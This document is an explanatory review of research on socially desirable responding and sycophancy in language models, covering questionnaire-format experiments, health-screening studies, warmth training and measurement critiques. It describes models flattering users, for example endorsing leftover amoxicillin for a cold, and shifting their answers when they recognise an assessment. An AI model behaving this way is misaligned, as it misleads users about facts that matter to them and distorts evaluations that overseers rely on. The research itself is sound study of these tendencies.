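# Socially desirable responses in large language models and their regulation

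## Socially desirable answers in people and in language models

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their replies often lean toward what people approve of or would like to hear. When models fill in a personality or health questionnaire, they tend to describe themselves more favourably if the questionnaire is easy to recognise. In conversation, they tend to agree with users, even users who are wrong. Psychologists have long studied flattering self-description in people, which they call socially desirable responding. AI researchers call the tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

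A familiar human example is the patient who drinks most evenings but tells the doctor it is a glass or two at weekends. Doctors can sometimes check with a blood test for phosphatidylethanol, a fat that the body forms only when alcohol is present and that remains detectable for two to four weeks. Rady and Cotter (2025), in *Integrating Phosphatidylethanol to Enhance Alcohol Quantification in Steatotic Liver Disease*, describe an American study that compared blood test results with what 279 patients with chronic liver disease had reported, and found that 58% had understated their drinking. The share depends a lot on who is tested. *The global burden of metabolic and alcohol-associated liver disease (MetALD)* cites a Danish study of 2,924 people in which 39.5% of those at risk from alcohol understated their intake, compared with 11.1% of those at risk for metabolic reasons.

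Some of these patients will have misremembered. Others have social reasons, which Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked 4,510 US adults about in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*. Their two surveys covered matters such as diet, exercise and medication, but not alcohol. The most common reason for keeping quiet was not wanting to be judged or lectured, at 82% in the younger sample and 64% in the older one. Only 21% and 16% picked "I wanted the health care provider to like me", so avoiding disapproval seems to matter more to patients than being liked.

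Suppose someone with a cold tells a chatbot that they have some amoxicillin left over from last year, and asks it to confirm that they should take it because antibiotics clear up colds. The belief is wrong, since amoxicillin acts on bacteria and viruses cause colds. If the user had asked neutrally whether antibiotics cure a cold, the chatbot would have said no. Because the user has already stated an answer, it replies that starting the amoxicillin sounds sensible. Unlike the patient, who misreported a fact about themselves to look better, the chatbot has misreported a fact about medicine to suit the user.

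### Socially desirable responding

Socially desirable responding means giving answers that look good by general social norms instead of accurate ones. Some papers on language models call this "social desirability bias". Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown, in *Response biases*, count it among the systematic tendencies that make questionnaire answers depend on something other than the trait being measured. Psychologists have mostly tried to detect it with statements about behaviour that people approve of but seldom manage ("I always pick up my litter on the street") or frown on but commonly show ("I like to gossip at times"). A respondent who claims all of the rare virtues and none of the common faults is probably answering to look good.

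Such a person may or may not be aware of it, a distinction the psychologist Delroy Paulhus drew in 1984. In impression management, the patient knows it was six drinks and deliberately says two. In self-deception, the patient sincerely believes they are a light drinker and says so. Paulhus built the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a questionnaire, around this difference. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives a sample statement for each half. "I am a completely rational person" belongs to the self-deception scale, since hardly anyone is completely rational, yet some people believe they are. "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" belongs to the impression management scale, where a flat denial is suspicious.

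The two-part picture has good support, although *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* notes that some studies find a different structure in the answers. A more serious problem is that some people who say they pick up their litter are telling the truth. Wetzel and colleagues report evidence that the scales partly measure a real trait, a kind of self-control in dealing with others, so correcting a personality score for social desirability can discard accurate information. Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* acknowledges that nobody has yet solved the problem of separating style from content. The lab turned instead to overclaiming, a technique in which people rate how well they know a list of names, events and findings, about a fifth of which the researchers have made up. Claiming to know something that does not exist is an error whatever the respondent's character,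 so the technique, like the blood test, provides a check that doesn't rely on the person's own word.

### Sycophancy, acquiescence and tact

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the particular user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, though not everyone uses the word this way. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) complain that the term has no consistent definition and that researchers apply it to agreeing with false claims, praising excessively and withholding criticism. These behaviors can occur separately. For example, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can praise an essay lavishly while rejecting its thesis, or accept the thesis without praising the essay.

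Sycophancy and socially desirable responding differ in whose approval the answer would win. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, treat sycophancy as desirability-seeking that depends on the particular user, and socially desirable responding as its counterpart in questionnaires, where the standard is society's broad norms. The patient who understates their drinking doesn't need to know the doctor's personal opinions, but the chatbot would have given the opposite answer about amoxicillin if the user had said that antibiotics are useless for colds.

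Agreeing with a user is not always sycophantic, since users are often right. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions that a reply must all meet to count as sycophantic. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a hint at the answer they hope for. The reply must move toward that cue. The move must also make the reply less sound, for instance by dropping a correction, leaving a shaky premise unchallenged or overstating certainty. The amoxicillin reply meets all three conditions. A model that changes its answer because the user gave good new evidence is not sycophantic, because it does not meet the third.

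Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of what they say, so it doesn't depend on knowing which answers are admirable or caring who is asking. Wetzel and colleagues class it as a response style, a preference for one part of the answer scale that is mostly independent of content. Giving a socially desirable answer, by contrast, requires understanding the statement.

Tact changes the wording of an answer but not its content, so a reply can be polite without being deferential, or the reverse. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, illustrate this with a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge poor. A tactful reply acknowledges the poem's appeal and then says that it has important flaws. The reply "I like the poem" is curt but still sycophantic, because the model has changed its verdict.

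Common measures of sycophancy do not always distinguish it from considerateness, so some of what the literature counts as sycophancy is probably just good manners. Isley and colleagues took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a model rewrite them in a more considerate tone without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet several common measures scored the rewrites as markedly more sycophantic. Readers rated the considerate versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and this held even among readers who thought the person was in the wrong.

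In practice, instructions about a model's tone can also change its judgement. Isley and colleagues also compared a model's verdict on a quarrel told by the user with its verdict on the same quarrel told by a neutral third party. On their scale, 0.5 means that the teller makes no difference, and higher values mean that the model goes easier on the user. A plain instruction to be more considerate moved Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model settled its answer before revising the tone, the figure was 0.48.

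Training that changes a model's tone can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models from 2024 to sound warmer. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical exam questions. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals. Training three of the models to give cold, concise answers did not consistently reduce accuracy, which suggests that the warmth caused the additional errors.

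### Telling them apart

Sycophancy and socially desirable responding can lead to opposite answers. For example, a user might write that everybody fiddles their tax return and that anyone who denies it is lying, then ask the chatbot to play an ordinary adult and say whether it would fiddle too. The sycophantic answer is "Of course, who doesn't?" The socially desirable answer is "Never, I declare every penny", which contradicts the user. A developer who suppresses one tendency has therefore not necessarily reduced the other.

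Another user has a mole that has changed colour and asks whether it is silly to worry. "You're right, it's probably nothing" agrees with the suggestion that the worry is silly and leaves out what the user most needs to know. "It isn't silly at all, and a doctor should look at it soon" is just as kind, and even reassures the user about having worried. This second reply is tactful because it gives the same medical advice as a blunt one would.

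A model that agrees with the statement "I keep my promises" could be acquiescing, giving a socially desirable answer, or accurately describing its behaviour. Adding the statement "I sometimes break promises" helps a little, because a model that agrees with both is acquiescing. If it rejects the second statement, social desirability and accuracy both remain possible explanations. To distinguish between them, one has to change the circumstances, for example by making the questionnaire harder to recognise, and see whether the answer changes. Testing for sycophancy works the same way, by comparing answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion.

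### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set in stages. In the first stage, the model processes an enormous body of web pages, books, forums and computer code, predicting how each passage continues one word or piece of a word at a time. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the real continuation slightly more probable. People wrote most of this text, and people present themselves well, soften bad news and give way to one another. The model has to pick up those patterns to predict the text accurately, even though nothing at this stage rewards it for pleasing anyone.

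The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce five more, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations in which the reply does what the user asked. This further training on a smaller, selected set of examples is called fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to make their models warmer.

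Developers then use preference training to adjust the model toward answers that human raters, or a model of them, score highly. In the usual version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

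Human raters may prefer an answer because it is correct or because it is agreeable, and the recorded choice looks the same either way, so training on these choices can reward agreeableness. Sharma and colleagues, as summarised in *PARROT* (2025), found that models trained on human comparisons give extra weight to answers that match the user's beliefs. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* suggests that sycophancy may be helpfulness taken to an extreme, since assuming that the user is right is an easy way to appear helpful. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much each stage of training contributes. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) tested four models that had all gone through human-feedback training, but could not trace the differences between them to particular training choices because OpenAI keeps the data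 and reward models private.

Language models can give socially desirable answers without wanting approval. The headline of Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) is a figure of speech. In the interview below it, the psychologist Johannes Eichstaedt, who ran personality experiments on models, explains that nobody told a model during training how to answer a personality survey. "Wants to please" is shorthand for the way a model's answers regularly shift toward approval when it is given certain cues. Okada and colleagues likewise interpret questionnaire scores as response tendencies under standard prompts, not as evidence of human-like inner dispositions. This also makes Paulhus's distinction hard to apply to models, because it depends on whether respondents know that their answers are rosier than the truth. A shift in a model's answers does not show whether the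 model has any view of itself that it could report sincerely or insincerely.

### Measuring a shift in human standard deviations

Questionnaires use different scales, so a shift of four points may be large on one and trivial on another. To compare shifts across questionnaires, researchers use the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically fall from their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Researchers divide a model's shift by the standard deviation of people's scores to express it in human standard deviations.

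O'Malley had models answer an alcohol screening questionnaire in the role of a random member of the public. OpenAI's o1 averaged 11.74 when given one question at a time, above the usual threshold of 8 for hazardous drinking. It averaged 7.22, just under the threshold, when given the whole questionnaire at once. The human standard deviation on this test is 3.47, so the 4.52-point drop equals 1.3 human standard deviations. A person who started at the average and moved that far would pass roughly 90% of the population, about the size of the shift that Eichstaedt's co-author Aadesh Salecha describes for extroversion. Models don't drink, so neither score is the true one, and O'Malley uses the human standard deviation only as a common unit to give a sense of scale.

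An effect size of 2 in one paper can be a larger change in score than an effect size of 8 in another, because papers divide the change by different measures of spread. On an anxiety questionnaire, GPT-4o mini's average fell by 8.15 points, or 2.4 human standard deviations. The same fall comes to 8.6 when divided by the spread among the model's own repeated runs, which vary much less than people do. Okada and colleagues divide by the spread of the shifts across 50 invented characters that each model played.

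## How models change their answers when they recognise a questionnaire

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) were the first to find that language models shift their answers when a questionnaire becomes easier to recognise, in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They tested models that the developers have since replaced.

### Personality items in growing batches

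The experiment used a standard questionnaire of 100 statements about the Big Five personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Respondents use a five-point scale to rate how well each statement describes them. People generally consider low neuroticism and high scores on the other four traits desirable.

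Salecha and colleagues split the questionnaire into batches of between one and 20 statements and opened a new session for each batch, so the model could not see earlier batches. A model rating one statement, such as a remark about keeping a tidy desk, has little to show where it comes from, while a model rating 20 sees a fifth of the questionnaire. The instructions differed only in how many ratings they asked for. Over 30 runs, GPT-4's average scores changed as follows.

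| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time | Shift toward the desirable end, in human standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |
| Average | | | 1.20 |

"You never see this in humans," Eichstaedt told Stanford HAI. GPT-4's scores were also more flattering than the human average for all five traits when it rated 20 items at a time, but fairly close to the average when it rated one at a time. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives the human averages, which come from a different Big Five questionnaire and are converted to the same five-point scale. They include 3.55 for conscientiousness, 3.66 for agreeableness and 3.04 for neuroticism.

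All eight models in the study shifted their answers in the socially desirable direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-4 shifted by 1.06 human standard deviations between batches of one question and batches of ten, Llama 3 by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, GPT-3.5 by 0.48, and Llama 2 by 0.18. Larger and more recent models tended to shift more.

The researchers suspected that the models were inferring the purpose of the items, so they tested recognition separately. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Models that recognised the survey more often tended to shift their answers more, though PaLM 2 recognised it more often than GPT-3.5 and shifted less. Newer models are also better at most things, so the correlation alone would not be convincing evidence that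 recognition causes the shift.

Researchers tested this more directly by telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey. Its answers then shifted toward the socially desirable end of the scale even when it saw only one item, about as much as they did when it saw five items without being told. This is the paper's strongest evidence that recognising the survey triggers the shift, because one item with a label is still a very short prompt.

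### What the controls rule out

GPT-4 might have memorised published answers to these exact statements, so Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the statements by hand and found a shift of similar size. The results also changed little when they shuffled the statements or varied the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) from 0 to 1.2.

Acquiescence was harder to exclude, because a model that agrees more readily when given many statements together would also score higher on extraversion. Reverse-keyed items help detect this, since agreeing with "I am not talkative" lowers the score. When the researchers reversed every item, the shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations, while with only positively worded items it was 1.15.

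Acquiescence cannot explain the whole effect, because on its own it would have lowered extraversion scores on the reversed version. It may not account for exactly the missing half either, because the reversed statements contained negations, and Salecha and colleagues note that such items tend to behave differently from positive ones anyway. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) makes a broader objection in its title, that the measurement method produces most of what looks like personality in these scores.

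### Health questionnaires

O'Malley applied the same idea to four health questionnaires and four OpenAI models, collecting the data in April 2025. The GAD-7 measures anxiety, the PHQ-9 measures depression, and the AUDIT measures hazardous drinking. The FANTASTIC lifestyle assessment covers habits such as exercise, diet and smoking, and is the only one of the four on which a higher score indicates a healthier result.

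In the isolated condition, each model, playing a random member of the public, received each item in a separate call. In the full-questionnaire condition, it received all the items together. Some items concern suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so some models occasionally refused to give a number. O'Malley reran those trials until each combination had 100 complete trials. The table gives average scores in the isolated condition, then in the full-questionnaire condition.

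| Questionnaire | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety (0–21) | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 |
| Depression (0–27) | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 |
| Alcohol (0–40) | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 |
| Lifestyle (0–100) | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 |

The score moved significantly toward the desirable end in 14 of the 16 combinations. The largest shift was 3.4 human standard deviations, for GPT-4o mini on depression. The PHQ-9 asks how often nine symptoms have bothered the respondent over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). GPT-4o mini's total fell from 17.5 in the isolated condition to 5.6 on the full questionnaire. The average per item fell from almost 2, the score for "more than half the days", to about 0.6.

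For a real patient, these scores would usually lead to different care. Doctors usually read a PHQ-9 score of 15 to 19 as moderately severe depression, and would normally talk to the patient about medication or psychotherapy. A score of 5 to 9 counts as mild, and the usual response is to monitor the patient and repeat the questionnaire later. Neither score is a diagnosis, because the PHQ-9 only identifies people who need a proper assessment. GPT-4o mini's anxiety score also fell from severe to mild on the GAD-7, where moderate anxiety starts at 10 and severe anxiety at 15.

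The alcohol test produced both exceptions. GPT-4o's score barely fell, and the change was not statistically significant after O'Malley's correction for 16 comparisons. GPT-4o mini's score rose on the full questionnaire, indicating more drinking. Both models had started near the bottom of the scale, which left GPT-4o's score little room to fall but does not explain why GPT-4o mini's rose. The two o1 models started at 12 or 13, and their scores fell. On anxiety and depression, o1's scores shifted least of the four models', so a researcher could not remove the effect by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

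The 14 shifts were socially desirable, as O'Malley says, but all 14 also brought the model closer to the published human averages. Those averages are about 3 for both anxiety and depression, 3.8 for alcohol and 73.9 for lifestyle. O'Malley treats them only as a rough guide, because the prompt gave the imaginary person no age, sex or nationality. Still, a model that gave more typical answers when it saw the full questionnaire would have produced much the same pattern as one that gave more flattering answers. The personality experiment helps more to separate these explanations, because GPT-4 went past the human average.

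### Why the effect sizes are so large

O'Malley reports effect sizes of up to 8.6, while psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. They are so high partly because O'Malley divides each shift by the small spread among a model's own runs. A model can therefore have a larger effect size than another even if its score changes less. On the depression questionnaire, GPT-4o's score fell by 6.2 points and o1-mini's by 5.9, but their effect sizes were 2.3 and 3.4 because o1-mini's answers were more uniform. O'Malley regards the 100 trials as repeated draws from one nearly fixed set of answers, not as 100 respondents. The statistical tests show that the format reliably changes a given model's answers, but not how other models would behave, however many trials one runs.

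### Competing explanations

O'Malley favours the explanation that a model infers from the full questionnaire that it is being assessed, and that this triggers habits learned in training. The main support is Salecha and colleagues' finding that labelling a single item was enough to change the answers. But that finding concerns personality items, and O'Malley did not check whether the models could name the health questionnaires in either format.

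A longer prompt full of symptoms might instead lead the model to answer in a formal clinical style, whether or not it infers that it is being assessed. The single labelled item shows that the answers can change without a long prompt. It is weaker evidence against a change of style, since the words "personality survey" could cause one by themselves.

Neighbouring answers can also influence a model. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave older models a 120-item personality test and kept the earlier questions and answers in view. The answers generally became more consistent, and the GPT models' personality scores shifted considerably. The researchers then falsified the record so that the model appeared to have chosen the neutral option every time. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which had rarely picked that option, now picked it for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama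 3.1 8B picked it for every item. The neutral option had not become more desirable, so the models were following the pattern in the record. In a full questionnaire, where a model can also see its own earlier answers, one desirable answer may make the next more likely. This could enlarge a shift, but it would not explain why the shift usually starts in the desirable direction.

O'Malley also suggests that mixing positive and negative items evens out the tone of the prompt and pulls answers toward the middle of the scale. The depression scores are evidence against this. In the isolated condition, the models averaged 1.5 to 1.9 per item, at or slightly above the midpoint of 1.5, and the full questionnaire moved all four models further from the midpoint. The PHQ-9 also contains only symptoms, so it has no positive items to balance them.

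A related possibility fits the data better. The isolated scores may be uninformative, because a model with no basis for an answer picks something near the middle. This cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because none of the four models was near the middle when it saw the alcohol items one at a time. O'Malley wrongly places the o1 models well above the midpoint for alcohol; their score of 13 out of 40 is below it.

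O'Malley proposes separating these explanations by keeping prompt length constant and varying only whether the prompt reveals the purpose. Popa, Cola and colleagues did something close to this in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026), using seven models from seven companies, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.3 and Mistral Large 3. They measured three disagreeable traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The baseline prompt promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Other prompts described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment centre or an evaluation for a court.

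Most models scored lower on the disagreeable traits when the situation rewarded a good impression, and higher when it rewarded a bad one. The job situation generally had more influence than the court situation, and psychopathy scores moved less consistently than the others. The prompts conveyed the incentive only through the situation and did not tell the models to fake their answers, so the result supports the view that models respond to the apparent purpose of a test. It also suggests that the direction of the change depends on what the situation rewards.

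### Other vendors and newer models

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating O'Malley's comparison in *When AI Takes the Couch*. They addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients, then gave them a range of psychological questionnaires, either one item per turn or all at once. Versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-5 behaved much as O'Malley's models had. In extended-thinking mode, ChatGPT scored 12 out of 21 for anxiety when it received the items one at a time and 0 when it received them together. The score fell from 7 to 0 for one version of Grok and stayed at 7 for another.

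By contrast, the anxiety score of Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 15 to 19 on the full questionnaire, and that of the faster version rose from 7 to 16, although Gemini often identified the questionnaires. Claude mostly declined to play the client. The Gemini results are single scores for each version, with no measure of spread, and the models were describing themselves, not a member of the public. Even so, they suggest that not every model looks healthier once it recognises a health questionnaire.

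A further experiment by Khadangi and colleagues shows that the same set of models can recognise a questionnaire and still answer it very differently depending on the preceding conversation. In 100 sessions the interviewer put the GAD-7 items one at a time, and afterwards the models correctly named the questionnaire in every session. The average score was 13.1 after a warm, supportive conversation and 14.0 after one in the style of cognitive therapy. It was 0.04 after a neutral interview and 0 when the interviewer declined to engage with feelings. Therapy clients normally have troubles to describe, so a high score may fit a warm session just as a low score fits a formal one. The models might also have recognised the questionnaire only when asked to name it.

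Presenting items one at a time does not necessarily hide the test. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) showed 21 models single items with a list of traits and asked which trait each item measured. The models averaged 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GPT-5 made almost no mistakes. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to produce a particular score, it missed by an average of only 0.1 points per item. Most models were much worse at reproducing the items' wording, which fits the earlier finding that paraphrasing makes little difference.

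If a new model scores the same in both conditions, it may be free of the bias, or it may have recognised the test from the first item and given desirable answers throughout. Some indirect evidence suggests that the effects of training depend on recognisable wording. According to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), training models to follow instructions strengthened their characteristic answers on a well-known values questionnaire, but not on versions with fewer clues to what each item measured.

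Newer models can tell which answers look good. Okada and colleagues gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families a personality questionnaire twice, asking them first to answer honestly and then to make the best possible impression. All 45 comparisons, one for each model and trait, moved in the desirable direction, though the shifts were much smaller when the models had to choose between equally desirable statements. This shows that the models can fake on request, but not whether they do so unasked. The newer models' usual profile isn't uniformly flattering either. In *Effects of personality steering*, GPT-5 was far more conscientious and less neurotic than the average person, but very slightly less extraverted.

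### Simulated patients and synthetic health data

Medical schools have begun to use language models as simulated patients so that students can practise taking a history. Real patients understate their drinking, so a simulated patient who does the same gives students useful practice in asking again. *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient* lists sticking to the case and not revealing information too early among the requirements for such a system. A shift toward respectable answers could help a model meet both requirements, provided that the teacher has specified the truth. A student can uncover an understatement if the case notes specify six drinks a night and the patient admits to two, but not if the notes omit drinking and the model merely invents a moderate drinker.

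The same tendency could also make simulated patients too easy to deal with. O'Malley warns that students might meet only cooperative, articulate people who take their tablets, and get little practice with patients who don't. O'Malley based this prediction on the questionnaire scores and did not test it on students.

Synthetic health data are answers that a model generates in place of those of real respondents, for example to try out a survey before paying for a human sample. A shift in the model's answers makes these data wrong. Suppose a researcher uses GPT-4o mini to estimate how many people would screen positive for depression at the common threshold of 10. Going by O'Malley's averages and spreads, practically everyone would screen positive if the researcher sent the items one at a time, but only one or two people in a hundred would if the researcher sent the full questionnaire. A reader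 could not detect this effect of the format unless the researcher reported the prompt, as O'Malley recommends.

Correcting the average would not make such data usable. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a workplace survey in the roles of real Lithuanian employees, then compared the models' answers with the employees' own. The models got the direction of many relationships right, such as how answers differ between managers and other staff. But they used too little of the answer scale, and they produced statistically significant links in four of seven cases where the human data showed none. The best model did no better than a statistical formula that used no language model. A predictor trained on the synthetic answers and tested on real people did worse than always guessing the average. Neither telling the models to avoid bias nor showing them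 examples of real employees' answers closed the gap.

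## Whether questionnaires measure social desirability in models

The shifts in the previous section are all changes in questionnaire scores. They can reveal socially desirable responding only if the model's answers depend on what the statements mean, and there are reasons to doubt this. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) show in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a model can ignore the statements and still score like an ordinary person. If half the items on a five-point questionnaire are reverse-keyed, giving any one answer to every item produces a score of exactly 3, and human averages are not far from 3.

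### A pull toward one end of the scale

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking, for a total of 29 instruments if each Big Five trait is counted separately. They compared the models' answers with Big Five answers from 20,993 people and risk-taking answers from another 1,507.

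Their method splits each answer into a part that depends on the statement and a part that does not:

answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The midpoint is 3 on a five-point scale. The key is +1 for an ordinary (forward-keyed) item such as "I respect others" and −1 for a reverse-keyed item such as "I get back at others". The trait is the respondent's level of agreeableness in this case. The bias is a pull toward one end of the scale regardless of the statement's content, and the noise is whatever remains.

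The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Half the difference between the two averages therefore gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

trait = midpoint + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

bias = (forward average + reverse average) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones, so it agrees that it respects others and, less strongly, that it gets back at them. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.8/2 = 3.4, and its bias toward agreement is 7.6/2 − 3 = 0.8. The model is slightly agreeable and strongly inclined to say yes. A researcher would have reported a very agreeable 4.2 from the forward items alone, or a disagreeable 2.6 from the reverse-keyed items alone after flipping the scores as usual.

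To find out whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in bias, Meyer and colleagues correlated the forward averages with the reverse averages. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who are high on one average are low on the other, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism it was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. Adding 1 to the correlation and halving the result gives the share of the variation that comes from bias, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, the share ranged from 9 to 16% in people and from 81 to 90% in models. Five of the models gave the same number 300 times, but leaving them out only lowers the models' range to about 78 to 87%.

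Those percentages cover only the Big Five. For all 29 instruments, the researchers measured how well the items of each scale agreed with one another, which psychologists usually take as a sign of reliability. In models, this agreement depended almost entirely on the proportion of reverse-keyed items, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. Agreement was very high on scales whose items were all keyed in the same direction but fell to about zero on balanced scales, which suggests that the bias had produced the models' apparent consistency.

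Better models have less social desirability bias, but size made little difference among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about as much bias as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as much as the typical person on openness and extraversion.

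### What the objection leaves standing

Socially desirable responding depends on an item's content, so it is not a bias in this sense. A model playing the role of a good person agrees more with "I respect others" and less with "I get back at others". The table continues the example above, first shifting every item's score half a point toward the desirable answer, then half a point toward agreement.

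| | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| More desirable answers | 4.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| More agreement with everything | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

Meyer and colleagues point out that the desirable shift is counted entirely in the trait estimate. Social desirability may therefore still be present even though they find that bias dominates. The percentages also describe differences between models, so they would stay the same if every model moved half a point toward the desirable end.

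The experiment also did not test the shift in answers that occurs when a model recognises a questionnaire, because the main runs presented each item in a fresh conversation. The researchers ran the open models with earlier items visible, but only to check that the pattern in reliability held. In the main runs, the models' trait estimates clustered around the midpoint, roughly where Salecha and colleagues found GPT-4's scores when they gave it one item at a time.

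The same arithmetic applies to Salecha and colleagues' check for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. They found shifts of 1.15 human standard deviations for positively worded items and 0.54 for reversed items. Averaging the two removes the effect of acquiescence and leaves a shift of about 0.85. This rough figure suggests that most of the personality effect is movement toward desirable answers rather than acquiescence.

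A general drift toward low numbers is harder to rule out in O'Malley's health results. The depression and anxiety questionnaires list only symptoms, so they have no reverse-keyed items to distinguish such a drift from admitting fewer symptoms. The lifestyle questionnaire offers some reassurance, because higher scores there mean a healthier lifestyle and the same models' scores rose, whereas the drift would have lowered them.

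It is unclear where the acquiescence bias comes from. Training that rewards agreeableness might teach models to say yes, but some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement. Acquiescence may also partly overlap with social desirability. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the bias in people at around 10% and mentions one possible explanation, that respondents avoid contradicting the presumed authority behind the questionnaire, which would make some yes-saying a form of politeness.

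A larger study shows that a questionnaire can barely distinguish models yet still detect a change they share. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits were so closely correlated, at 0.92 or above, that they amounted to one. Yet models trained to follow instructions scored systematically closer to the desirable end than their base versions. Both the correlations and the shift would appear if models mostly rated how good each statement sounds, though a common response bias could also contribute to the correlations.

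Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 complete questionnaires in Russian, which should have made the tests easy to recognise. Yet almost all the models scored high on neuroticism, the opposite of a flattering profile. A habit of agreeing with items would be enough to cause this on a scale where most items describe worries. Models may also present themselves differently in Russian, or recognising a test may affect their answers less than the English-language experiments suggest.

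### Choosing between equally desirable statements

Reverse-keyed items reveal a habit of agreeing but don't stop a respondent from picking the flattering answer. Psychologists try to prevent that with forced-choice tests, in which the respondent compares two statements that sound equally good or equally bad. Okada and colleagues built such a test for language models.

They first needed to know how desirable each statement was. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statements from 1 to 9, thirty times each. As a check, the researchers had both models rate 100 adjectives for which human ratings exist, and the correlation with the human ratings was 0.95. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs in which the two statements concern different traits but have nearly the same desirability. The largest gap within a pair was 0.18 points. Three of the pairs were:

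| First statement | Second statement | Desirability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Accept people as they are" (agreeableness) | "Enjoy hearing new ideas" (openness) | 8.75 and 8.75 |
| "Am the life of the party" (extraversion) | "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (openness) | 6.47 and 6.45 |
| "Cut others to pieces" (low agreeableness) | "Dislike myself" (neuroticism) | 1.00 and 1.02 |

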